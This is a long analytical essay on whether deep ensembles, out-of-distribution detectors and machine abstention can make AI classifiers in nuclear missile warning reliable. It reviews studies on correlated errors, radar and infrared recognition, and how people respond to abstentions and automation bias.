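A deep ensemble uses separate networks, typically five. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the standard method. Engineers train every network on the same data with the same architecture, but with different random starting weights and a different data order. They then average the predictions and measure the disagreement. They hope that training forces the networks to agree on familiar inputs but leaves them free to differ on unfamiliar ones. However, nothing in the procedure makes the networks differ on unfamiliar inputs.

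### What happens as the data shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared these methods on photographs, text and advertising data. The tests on photographs used 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths each. Every method became less accurate and less well calibrated as the test data shifted further from the training data. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images and small shifts but failed on larger ones. Ensembles did best on most measures, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Larger single networks did not match them, so the gain did not come from size alone.

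In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), even the best method, a deep ensemble, had a calibration error of 20.6 percentage points on the most heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Dropout's error was 25.1 points on those images, compared with 2.1 points on clean ones. The ensemble's networks disagreed about twice as much as repeated dropout runs did, but this was still too little, since the ensemble got more than 40% of the corrupted images wrong.

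*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026) tested 12 methods on seven engineering datasets under realistic shifts. The tasks included predicting a power plant's output and the remaining life of a jet engine. Each method had to give a range that contained the true value 95% of the time. Under soft shift, the test data overlapped with the training data but had a different mix. Under hard shift, the test data came from conditions with little or no training data, such as hotter weather or a new kind of engine fault.

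| Method | No shift | Soft shift | Hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 65% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |

The figures are the average share of true values that fell inside the stated range. Under hard shift, the ensemble's ranges were generally wider where its errors were larger, with a median correlation of 0.65, but they were not wide enough. Abstaining on the widest ranges would therefore remove some of the worst errors, but a threshold chosen on familiar data could let through far more errors than planned. Tuning the settings on familiar data did not solve this, as the tuned settings beat the defaults in only 49% of cases under hard shift.

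Only one method in the benchmark, a weighted version of conformal prediction, could abstain. It abstained on 85% of inputs under hard shift and on 98% of inputs in the five datasets that required extrapolation. Lawal and colleagues consider this the right response, because the calibration data contain no information about those conditions. In missile warning, abstaining that often would leave nearly all the work to people.

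Results on satellite images are worse. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added simulated cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to the inputs of 16 image models. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest. No model could be expected to be accurate when cloud covers the whole image, but a safe one would become less confident. Nearly all of these became more overconfident. Having the models abstain on the 10% of images they were least confident about raised accuracy on clear images, but this benefit disappeared as the cloud thickened. Temperature scaling made almost no difference, and ensembles helped only partly.

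That was a hard test for ensembles, because the five members shared one large network and differed only in a small final layer. If the shared network discarded the evidence that something was wrong, no member could recover it. Fully separate networks might do better, but separate training doesn't guarantee it. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained networks for data about connected objects made nearly the same predictions, even when shifts in the data increased their errors.

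Other experiments have clearly succeeded. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, used deep ensembles to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in simulations of a changing climate. Disagreement between ensemble members reliably rose as the changing climate made predictions worse, while the estimate of noise became less reliable. An ensemble can therefore detect a shift if its members extrapolate in different ways, but tests on familiar data do not show whether they will.

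### How shared errors defeat agreement

Suppose three classifiers are each wrong on 1% of inputs, and the system abstains unless all three agree. With only two classes, models that are wrong give the same answer, so the system makes an error whenever all three are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens on 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of inputs, or one in a million. Now suppose all three models share a tenth of their errors, perhaps because their training data have the same gap. All three are then wrong on at least 0.1 × 0.01 of inputs, or one in a thousand.

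If c is the common share of errors, p is each model's error rate and n is the number of models, the chance that all are wrong is roughly

c × p + ((1 − c) × p)ⁿ

Adding models shrinks only the second term.

| Share of errors common to all | Three models all wrong | Ten models all wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
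| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |

Operators would have trouble noticing that the models share errors. At 10,000 hot spots a day, three independent models would disagree on about 297 and make a unanimous error once every 100 days. If they shared a tenth of their errors, they would disagree on about 268 and make ten unanimous errors every day. The number of abstentions would be similar in both cases, so operators could detect the difference only by checking the unanimous answers against the truth.

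### Programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before modern neural networks. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a computer runs them all on each input and takes the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested this assumption with a simple anti-missile program that used simulated radar reflections to determine whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor.

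Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program without discussing the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected from the reported statistics if failures were independent. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests.

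The shared mistakes came from difficult parts of the problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Separating the programmers did not prevent such mistakes, and in a preliminary analysis every shared fault involved programs from both universities.

Most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one application, and say that several versions may still be worth having, though less reliable than the independence calculation predicts.

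Forty years later, AI-written programs also failed together more often than they would have by chance. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding systems and tested 48 versions in three programming languages. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

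Voting still reduced the average number of failed tests, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. The worst single version failed on 10,469 tests and the worst group of three on 419, so voting removed most of the failures of a single bad program, but not the failures that two members of a group had in common.

### Shared errors among recent models

Mixing different AI models reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs written by 12 language models for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, the figure was 24%. Changing the programming language or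 the prompt mattered much less than changing the model.

Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. On ordinary tests, the average pair of programs had about two standard deviations more joint failures than expected if they failed independently. On edge cases, the excess was 3.4 standard deviations. This is a bad sign for warning systems, where designers want disagreement most on unusual inputs.

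Models that interpret images have the same weakness. *Hidden Clones* (2026) examined 17 models that answer questions about pictures and estimated that their shared errors made them equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two language models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Those models are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In the same study, a majority vote of 15 models got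 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5% right.

Those legal questions also show why abstention can prevent errors that voting does not. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a system that abstained on any disagreement would have answered at most 1.6% wrongly, compared with 15.7% for the vote. However, a single mistaken model can force a needless abstention, and with 15 models this could happen often.

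Language models share much of their training text, so these percentages do not apply directly to missile classifiers. But developers of missile classifiers would have few launch recordings, and several teams might well have to train on the same ones.

### Making errors less alike

Deep ensembles vary only the random starting weights and the order of the data, which may be too little to make their members' errors independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two language models that judged other models' answers differed only in the random seed of their final training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge was worth only about a tenth as much as adding an independent one. Both judges started from the same pre-trained model, so networks trained separately from scratch could differ more.

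Larger differences between models should help more. If models are trained on different recordings, a gap or wrong label in one collection need not affect them all. Models with different designs can also use the same data differently. One might classify the shape of a hot spot, while another checks whether its movement fits the physics of a rocket. Using different sensors makes the models differ even more, which is the reasoning behind dual phenomenology.

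Engineers still have to check what redundant components have in common. Knight and Leveson describe an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Hardware designers look for such common causes of failure and change the design to remove them, instead of hoping that separate development will prevent them.

What the system does after a disagreement also matters. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs and switched the lights to red when the results differed, which was a safe default because it stopped the trains. A nuclear warning chain has no equivalent safe default.

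### Several models, one sensor

No number of models can reveal a sensor fault that produces normal-looking data. If a faulty infrared detector produces exactly the same numbers as it would during a real launch, every model receives the same input in both cases and cannot tell the two apart. The models may all agree, and may even be right about what the numbers normally mean. An ensemble can help with a fault that produces strange data, such as a striped frame, but only if its members respond differently to that data.

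Lawal and colleagues include a real example of a nearly invisible fault. Researchers had placed a cheap air-quality sensor beside a certified analyser on an Italian road. Models learned to estimate carbon monoxide from the cheap sensor's readings between March and November 2004, then were used to estimate it through the winter. Cold weather and the sensor's age changed the relation between its readings and the true concentration, yet for each input, at most 1.6% of later readings fell outside the earlier range. From December to March, the deep ensemble's 95% ranges contained the true value only 77% to 84% of the time, depending on the month.

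The weighted conformal method did better. It abstained on 68% of the winter readings, and its ranges contained the true value for 95% of the rest. But like Rejectron, it first needed a collection of unlabelled new inputs, so it could not help with a sensor that fails minutes before a decision. The size of the error was known only because the certified analyser had measured the same air independently.

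A shared computer or data link can cause the same problem as a shared sensor. If infrared and radar data pass through one computer on the ground, a fault there can put the same false attack into both streams, and separate models for each stream would agree on it.

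## Experiments on radar and infrared data

Tests on military radar and infrared images are more relevant to missile warning than tests on photographs. In these tests, out-of-distribution detectors identify random noise almost perfectly but miss many unfamiliar vehicles. They also flag familiar vehicles when the radar views them from a new angle. These errors matter for nuclear warning because no classifier has ever been trained on a real attack, so an attack may also look unfamiliar.

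### Unknown vehicles in radar images

Most of these tests use synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes received by a moving antenna into an image. The standard dataset, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s and shows ten types of vehicle, nearly all Soviet military designs. Modern networks identify about 99% of the images correctly when they have been trained on all ten types and the viewing angle barely changes between training and testing.

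In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) trained classifiers on seven randomly chosen MSTAR vehicles and used the other three as unfamiliar inputs. The classifiers had at most 25 labelled images of each familiar vehicle, and missile warning may well have a similar shortage of data. The detector used the softmax score with outlier exposure on about 100,000 other radar images, mostly of ships. With 25 images per vehicle, its AUROC was 0.84 for the three held-out vehicles, 0.87 to 0.97 for simulated vehicles and above 0.99 for random noise. Without outlier exposure, the AUROC for noise was 0.21, meaning that the network usually assigned higher confidence to noise than to a familiar vehicle.

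If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to an FPR@95 of about 59%.

Inkawhich then tested the classifier on known vehicles seen from 30 degrees above the horizon instead of the 17 degrees used in training. Their scores fell into the same low range as those of the held-out vehicles, so a threshold strict enough to catch most unknown vehicles would also flag most known ones seen from the new angle. This trade-off may be less severe with other methods. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) reports precise rejection of unknown vehicles even when the viewing angle or the vehicle's version changed. In *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024), Xiao, Li and colleagues train the network to learn a reference point for "everything except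 this vehicle" and push each known vehicle away from its own reference point. They report better results than mainstream methods on public datasets.

Gaps in a classifier's training data can make its mistakes systematic. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) used 40 types of civilian vehicle from a newer collection, ATRNet-STAR. The network trained on images of 30 types at both 15 and 60 degrees, and of the other ten only at 15 degrees. At 60 degrees, it correctly identified 69% of images of the 30 types but only 9% of images of the other ten, and it labeled 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the 30. When no type had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22%, so having 60-degree images of only some types was worse for the remaining types than having none at all. Shaya suggests that the network learned to use the angle's effect on the image as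 a clue to the vehicle type. Shaya did not measure the network's confidence, so a detector might have caught some of these errors.

Some radars record a range profile, a single line of numbers that gives the strength of the echo at each distance and contains much less detail than an image. *From Unsupervised to Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection Methods for HRRP Targets* (2021) compares methods that learn a boundary around normal profiles and flag whatever falls outside it. Other researchers have built open-set classifiers for range profiles, including one, cited in *P-SER* (2026), that is based on the statistics of extreme values. These methods need few or no examples of the unfamiliar target, but they depend on a definition of "normal" that may change with the radar's view.

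### Infrared targets

Infrared detectors do worse as the target gets farther away. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) uses thermal images of eight types of civilian and military vehicles, five known to the system and three unknown. The system first picks the most likely known type. A second classifier, trained only to decide whether an image belongs to that type, then accepts or rejects the answer.

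| Distance | AUROC of the new detector | AUROC of the softmax baseline | Estimated FPR@95 of the new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 0.96 | 0.94 | 19% |
| 2 km | 0.96 | 0.95 | 19% |
| 3 km | 0.88 | 0.86 | 51% |

The last column uses the same bell-curve conversion as before. At 3 km the results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.086), partly because some choices of unfamiliar vehicle were harder than others. Safaei and colleagues cut out each vehicle using its known position and enlarged it, which a warning satellite could not do for an object nobody has located. A plume seen from high orbit would also cover far fewer pixels than these vehicles did, but it is much brighter than its surroundings, and the satellite can follow it for minutes.

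### From simulated to measured data

Any system meant to recognise a nuclear attack would have to learn from simulations. Radar researchers have measured how well learning from simulations works, because real images of foreign vehicles are also scarce.

Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, trained classifiers only on simulated images and tested them on real MSTAR images. They used ordinary 3D models from the internet, did not tune them to match the test vehicles, and varied the noise and background heavily during training. Accuracy reached 87%, a good result for the field. Two earlier attempts they cite, which also used only simulated images for training, reached 65% and almost 71%. The classifiers still got about 13 in every 100 images wrong, even though all the vehicles were of types they had been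 trained to recognize.

Accuracy also depended on physical details that a designer could easily leave out. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground before they return. Accuracy was 78% when the simulation ignored these bounces, 79% when it assumed perfectly flat ground, and between 82% and 86% when it assumed rough ground. Camus and colleagues could discover this because they had real images, whereas someone who simulates a massed attack has no real attack to compare it with.

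Results from unusually faithful simulations may not hold under less favourable conditions. The SAMPLE collection pairs real radar images with simulated ones that closely reproduce their vehicles and viewing conditions. Researchers who trained models on the simulated images reached almost 95% accuracy on the real ones, but Camus and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable test.

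An OOD detector could in principle warn operators when training on simulated data has failed. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues tested this at US Navy and Air Force laboratories in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). They trained networks on SAMPLE's simulated images with heavy random noise added. Networks trained without that noise classified only 11% to 26% of the real images correctly. Their nearest-neighbour detector had a threshold meant to flag 1% of images like the training data. The table gives the range across four networks.

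| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, 30 degrees above the horizon | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects | 100% | none possible |
| Random noise | 100% | none possible |

The detector flagged clean simulated images as unfamiliar far more often than real ones, even though the networks classified the clean images more accurately. Rainey and colleagues conclude that detecting unfamiliar images is a poor substitute for measuring whether a classifier still works.

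The flags did carry some information about the real images. The most accurate of the four networks misclassified 172 of 1,345. Abstaining on the 432 flagged images would have removed 96 of those errors and lowered the error rate on the rest from 12.8% to 8.3%. The other 336 abstentions would have been needless. These figures may overstate the benefit, since Rainey and colleagues had used some of the same real images to choose the noise level.

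### Northrop Grumman's false-track software

Northrop Grumman and the Space Force have tested a classifier called False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning on tracks from the missile warning satellites. It uses features such as motion, speed and altitude to separate real tracks from false ones. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), a Space Force announcement, reports that staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Those figures imply five or six real events a month, far fewer than the six to 20 missiles a shift that Hayes reports, so the two accounts probably count different things.

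In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding a real one. Operators would still have to examine about 1,300 tracks a month. Northrop Grumman reports a 70% reduction on its *Ground Systems* page. The Space Force planned to accept the software for operational use in early 2025.

Sodders does not give the number of real tracks in the study, so the perfect record is hard to interpret. If the tracks had the usual mix, only about 83 would have been real. A filter that discarded 3.5% of real missiles would have a 5% chance of keeping all 83. The study may have included many more real tracks.

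It is also unclear whether the software abstains. John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told C4ISRNET that the system would mark a track that "doesn't seem like a real missile" and still show it to the operator, who would decide. This resembles abstention, but Sodders describes the aim as reducing the false events that operators see, which the software cannot do if it shows them every doubtful track. Neither account gives a threshold, the share of tracks that the software passes on as doubtful, or an error rate for missile types absent from the training data.

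New missiles are the hardest case for this kind of filter. Stengel said engineers must add foreign weapons to the training data as they appear. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's solicitation, which Peck quotes, existing tools struggle to track emerging threats and "keep threat models current". Until a new weapon is added to the training data, one with an unusual speed or altitude might resemble a false track more than a known missile, and a filter with only two classes could discard it. An OOD detector would help if it sent the unfamiliar track to a person.

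### Why a flag may not distinguish a fault from an attack

Designers usually want an OOD detector to catch faults and unusual natural events before they cause a false alarm. But nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so an attack may also be outside the training data.

Suppose a detector flags 80% of sensor faults and 80% of real attacks, and that before the flag a fault is 999 times as likely as an attack. By Bayes' rule, a flag multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.8/0.8, or 1, so a fault is still 999 times as likely. The absence of a flag does not change the odds either, because the detector fails to flag 20% of each. A standing rule does not solve the problem. If officers treat every flagged event as a fault, they will dismiss 80% of real attacks, and if they treat each one as a possible attack, 80% of faults will become false alarms.

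The flag becomes informative if the two rates differ. This table keeps the rate for faults at 80% and varies the rate for attacks.

| Share of real attacks flagged | Effect of a flag on the odds of attack against fault | Effect of no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as for routine launches | divides them by 16 | multiplies them by 4.75 |
| 40% | halves them | triples them |
| 80% | none | none |
| 95% | multiplies them by 1.2 | divides them by 4 |

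An out-of-distribution flag is good evidence of a fault if attacks look like routine launches, but weak evidence of an attack if attacks look stranger than most faults. Engineers can measure how often the detector flags faults by collecting recordings of them, but they have no recordings of attacks with which to do the same. They therefore cannot tell officers whether a flag is evidence for or against an attack, or how strong that evidence is.

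Rainey and colleagues' results include a similar case. Their detector flagged all of the random noise and 82% to 96% of the real vehicles seen from a new angle. A flag would hardly help an operator tell noise from such a vehicle, although the absence of a flag would almost rule out noise.

Reporting the out-of-distribution score instead of a yes-or-no flag could help identify crude faults, because a striped frame may lie much farther from the training data than any missile does. A fault that produces plausible data would not stand out this way.

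The flag still separates faults and attacks from ordinary events. If a detector flags 5% of routine launches and 80% of attacks, a flag multiplies the odds that an event is an attack rather than a routine launch by 16. Officers learn that something unusual is happening, which may be useful, but they need other evidence to decide what it is.

### Test launches as a substitute for attacks

An attacking missile need not look strange. It has the same engine as one fired in a test, so its plume should have much the same brightness and burn time. Warning staff watch missiles on every shift, and space launches add many more examples of large rockets. A classifier probably has enough data to recognise the launch of a known missile seen by a known satellite.

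The weakness is that countries launch most test missiles and space rockets from a limited number of known sites, so a classifier may learn the site along with the rocket. Radar classifiers do rely on the background. Shaya blanked out the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR images and retrained the network on the backgrounds alone. It still identified the correct vehicle 63% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. A network trained on complete images from two simple scenes was right on 97% of held-out images from those scenes but only 23% of images from new ones. Hiding the background raised accuracy on new scenes to 31%. A model pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

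An attack could come from silo fields, forest roads or patches of ocean where the satellites have recorded few launches or none. A missile plume stands out from its background more clearly than a parked vehicle and probably changes less with viewing angle, so the loss of accuracy should be smaller than in Shaya's tests. Engineers could check this by training on launches from all sites but one and testing on launches from that site.

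Shaya also proposes a safeguard that needs no learned score. A radar's operators know the angle of each image, so software can calculate how far that angle is from the nearest training example of each candidate vehicle and refer the image to an analyst when the difference is large. Warning centres know where their satellites are, so they could map in advance which launch areas their recordings cover. The system would then give a reason for abstaining, such as "no recorded launches from this area", which would give officers more information than a general report that the data are unfamiliar.

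Test launches are least helpful for the combined assessment because they almost always involve one missile or a few, which leaves no real example of hundreds of simultaneous launches. Simulated attacks could fill the gap, but training on them would also make exercise data, such as the 1979 training tape, look familiar, so the detector might not flag it. An attack with a single missile of a known type could also go unflagged, since it could look exactly like a test.

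### Physical limits instead of familiarity

Physics applies to missiles that nobody has recorded. Once a ballistic missile's engine stops, gravity alone determines its path above the atmosphere, and the following quantity stays constant:

v²/2 − μ/r

Here v is the missile's speed, r is its distance from the centre of the Earth, and μ is 398,600 km³/s², a constant proportional to the Earth's mass. If a missile is moving at 7 km/s when its engine stops at an altitude of 200 km, it must slow to about 5.7 km/s by the time it reaches 1,200 km. A track that shows 7 km/s at both heights cannot be a missile coasting under gravity.

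Such a check could help distinguish an attack from a fault even when the flag does not. If 99% of real missiles and 5% of faults passed it, a pass would multiply the odds of an attack against a fault by about 20. Engineers could estimate both rates without data from a real attack, because every coasting missile obeys the same physical law and faults are available to study.

But the check takes time. During powered flight, thrust changes the missile's speed, so software can apply only looser limits, such as limits on acceleration and sudden jumps in position. It can apply the stricter test only after the engine stops. By then the bright plume has gone, so the measurements must come from radar or sensors that can track a cooler object. When a submarine launches from nearby, waiting for the engine to stop uses up much of the time available for a decision.

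Hypersonic glide vehicles are even harder to check because they use the atmosphere to turn. Motion limits wide enough to include them would also accept more faulty tracks, and a glider that exceeded the designers' estimates would fail the check like an impossible track.

Data can also be physically plausible without coming from a real missile. A realistic exercise recording would pass every check on motion, and an enemy could inject false tracks that pass too. These checks cannot distinguish an attack from a test launch either. A predicted impact point helps, because a missile heading for open ocean is less alarming than one heading for a capital, but the prediction is reliable only after the engine has stopped.

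## Experiments with people who receive the machine's abstentions

An abstention reduces errors only if the person who receives the case judges it better than the machine would have. In experiments, online volunteers and hospital clinicians decided differently after a machine abstained than when they worked alone. Engineers often estimate the benefit of abstention from records of decisions people made alone, which assumes that people would decide the same way in both situations.

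### What to tell the reviewer

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people recruited online whether photographs from automatic wildlife cameras contained an animal. All 80 photographs came from the roughly 1% on which a model had abstained, and the model's best guess was right for half of them. With each photograph, participants saw that the model had abstained, its best guess, both, or neither. The table gives the share of correct answers. The two figures in the right-hand column are derived from averages in the study.

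| | Model's answer hidden | Model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Abstention mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

People did best when they were told that the model had abstained but not what its answer was. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took the abstention as a sign of a difficult picture and concentrated harder. Compared with no message, seeing only the model's answer raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points on photographs the model got right but lowered it by 8.7 points on those it got wrong.

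On this evidence, when the classifier abstains on a track, a warning centre should show officers the track without the classifier's tentative label. The Defense Innovation Unit wants "confidence-scored alerts", which would put such labels in front of officers if they included doubtful answers along with their scores.

The participants and the model also tended to get the same photographs wrong. When the model's answer was hidden, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right and only 50.5% of those it got wrong. A human reviewer can therefore share errors with a classifier, as the members of an ensemble do. This overlap made the benefit of handing photographs to people very small. The model would have been right on 57.7% of all the photographs it abstained on. Weighting the participants' results to match that mix of right and wrong model answers gives about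 60%, a gain of two percentage points on 1% of the photographs, or about two extra correct answers in 10,000.

### Abstentions that clinicians took for a "no"

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Each clinician treated nine patients described in writing, all based on real cases of acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can each cause this condition, alone or together, so clinicians made three decisions per patient, one for each disease.

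The clinicians worked on the first three patients without a model's help. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of the model's predictions. For the remaining 134, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones. Before starting, this second group had to confirm that a deferral meant the patient might or might not have the condition. The results below cover only the decisions for which the model's prediction was wrong or withheld.

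| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated nearly all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have interpreted a deferral as the absence of a diagnosis, despite the instructions. The conditions for which the model gave an answer may also have come to mind more easily. Clinicians always assessed the patients without AI first, so tiredness may explain part of the increase in missed treatments, although it did not increase unneeded ones.

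If warning officers reacted the same way, abstentions would lead to more missed attacks. STRATCOM's habit of passing on a worst-case picture has the opposite effect, and the experiment cannot show which effect would be larger. It does show that a designer should not set Chow's thresholds using the error rate of people working alone, because the clinicians made errors in 38% of decisions alone and 45% after an abstention. With equal losses of 1,000 for both kinds of error, using the 45% rate instead of the 38% rate would narrow the abstention band from 0.24 to 0.10.

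Telling people that the model had abstained helped in the wildlife experiment but introduced a new error in this one. One difference is that each photograph involved a single question, whereas the medical model answered some questions about a patient and abstained on others. Missile warning resembles the medical case because a system might report a launch and its location but abstain on the type of missile, or classify nine tracks and leave the tenth undecided.

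### Definite answers and little time

When a detector fails to flag an unfamiliar input, the officer receives an ordinary, definite answer that may be wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on such answers more than their accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

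Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They changed it in 23% of the rounds with advice. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice contradicted the first answer about half the time, so people changed their answer in nearly half of those cases.

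Participants who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching peaked at 29%, compared with 19% for people with the least familiarity and 22% for those with the most. A short introduction to a new warning system could therefore be worse than none if it gave officers confidence in the system but little sense of its limits.

People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in the harder rounds, but these rounds combined less time with worse pictures, so it is hard to say how much time pressure mattered. The increase was slightly larger with human advice, so it was not specific to machines.

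Changing an answer was sometimes reasonable. In practice rounds with clear pictures and no time limit, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to follow advice from a system described as extensively tested. Experienced officers have more reason to trust their own judgement, though they could also be too slow to accept a correct warning.

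### What people infer when there is no flag

An OOD detector also affects how people treat the reports it does not flag. Psychologists use "compliance" to mean acting on an alarm and "reliance" to mean relaxing while the alarm is silent. In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) had 32 students steer a target on a screen while an automated aid helped them watch for faults. An aid that often missed faults mainly reduced the students' reliance. An aid that often raised false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance, and hurt overall performance more.

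A detector that often flags routine launches might therefore lead officers to distrust even its unflagged reports. One that seldom raises needless flags could lead them to trust those reports more, even if it misses most unfamiliar inputs. The students could learn from the aid's misses because faults occurred during the experiment, but officers might wait years for an unfamiliar missile, and their trust in unflagged reports could grow in the meantime.

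A definite answer can also discourage people from expressing their own doubts. In three studies, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants who received AI advice were less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong. A warning system that reports "missile launch" without an out-of-distribution flag could have the same effect on the officer who reads it.

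A direct test of whether the absence of a flag increases trust would give two groups the same classifier, add a detector for only one of them, and compare how often each group accepted wrong answers that carried no flag. The wildlife experiment could not make this comparison because the model had abstained on every photograph. The main results of the clinical experiment exclude the predictions that the selective system displayed. The evidence for an increase in trust is therefore indirect.

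### Rare targets

Nearly every undecided case that reaches a warning officer will be harmless, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in simulated baggage images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did.

Specialists have the same problem. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 scans in one session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. Radiologists could recognise most of the cancers but were less likely to report them when cancer was rare.

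This caution usually makes sense, because an ambiguous spot is less likely to be cancer when few patients have cancer, but it is dangerous if a miss is far worse than a needless second look.

In the earlier example based on photographs, reviewers would examine about 4,200 routine events for each hard unfamiliar event the detector caught, so their targets would be far rarer than one in 100. If reviewers missed 30% of the events the detector correctly flagged, a system that caught 36 hard events out of 100 would lead to the right response for only about 25. The real loss could be larger, since neither experiment tested such rare targets, or smaller if a missile is easier to recognise than a tumour.

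Supervisors could make unfamiliar events more frequent by adding simulated ones. With 50 needless flags a day, adding five or six simulated events would make about one in ten reviews an unfamiliar event. But this means putting artificial missile data into a live warning system, which is how the 1979 false warning began. A separate training console would avoid that danger, though officers would then know they were in an exercise and might search more carefully than usual.

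### Trained crews and lay participants

The effect of rare targets is the finding most likely to carry over to warning crews, because it appeared among specialists doing their normal work. The increase in missed treatments after an abstention also appeared among trained professionals, but they were deciding how to treat patients described in written cases, for a $50 gift card.

Experience with similar tools may matter more than skill at the task. The increase in missed treatments was about the same for physicians (11 percentage points) as for nurse practitioners and physician assistants (10 points), who have less medical training. But the increase was 13 points for the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and only 2 points for the 78 who had. Regular practice with an abstaining system might therefore protect warning officers. Jabbour and colleagues treat this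 comparison as exploratory because the experienced group was older and included more physicians.

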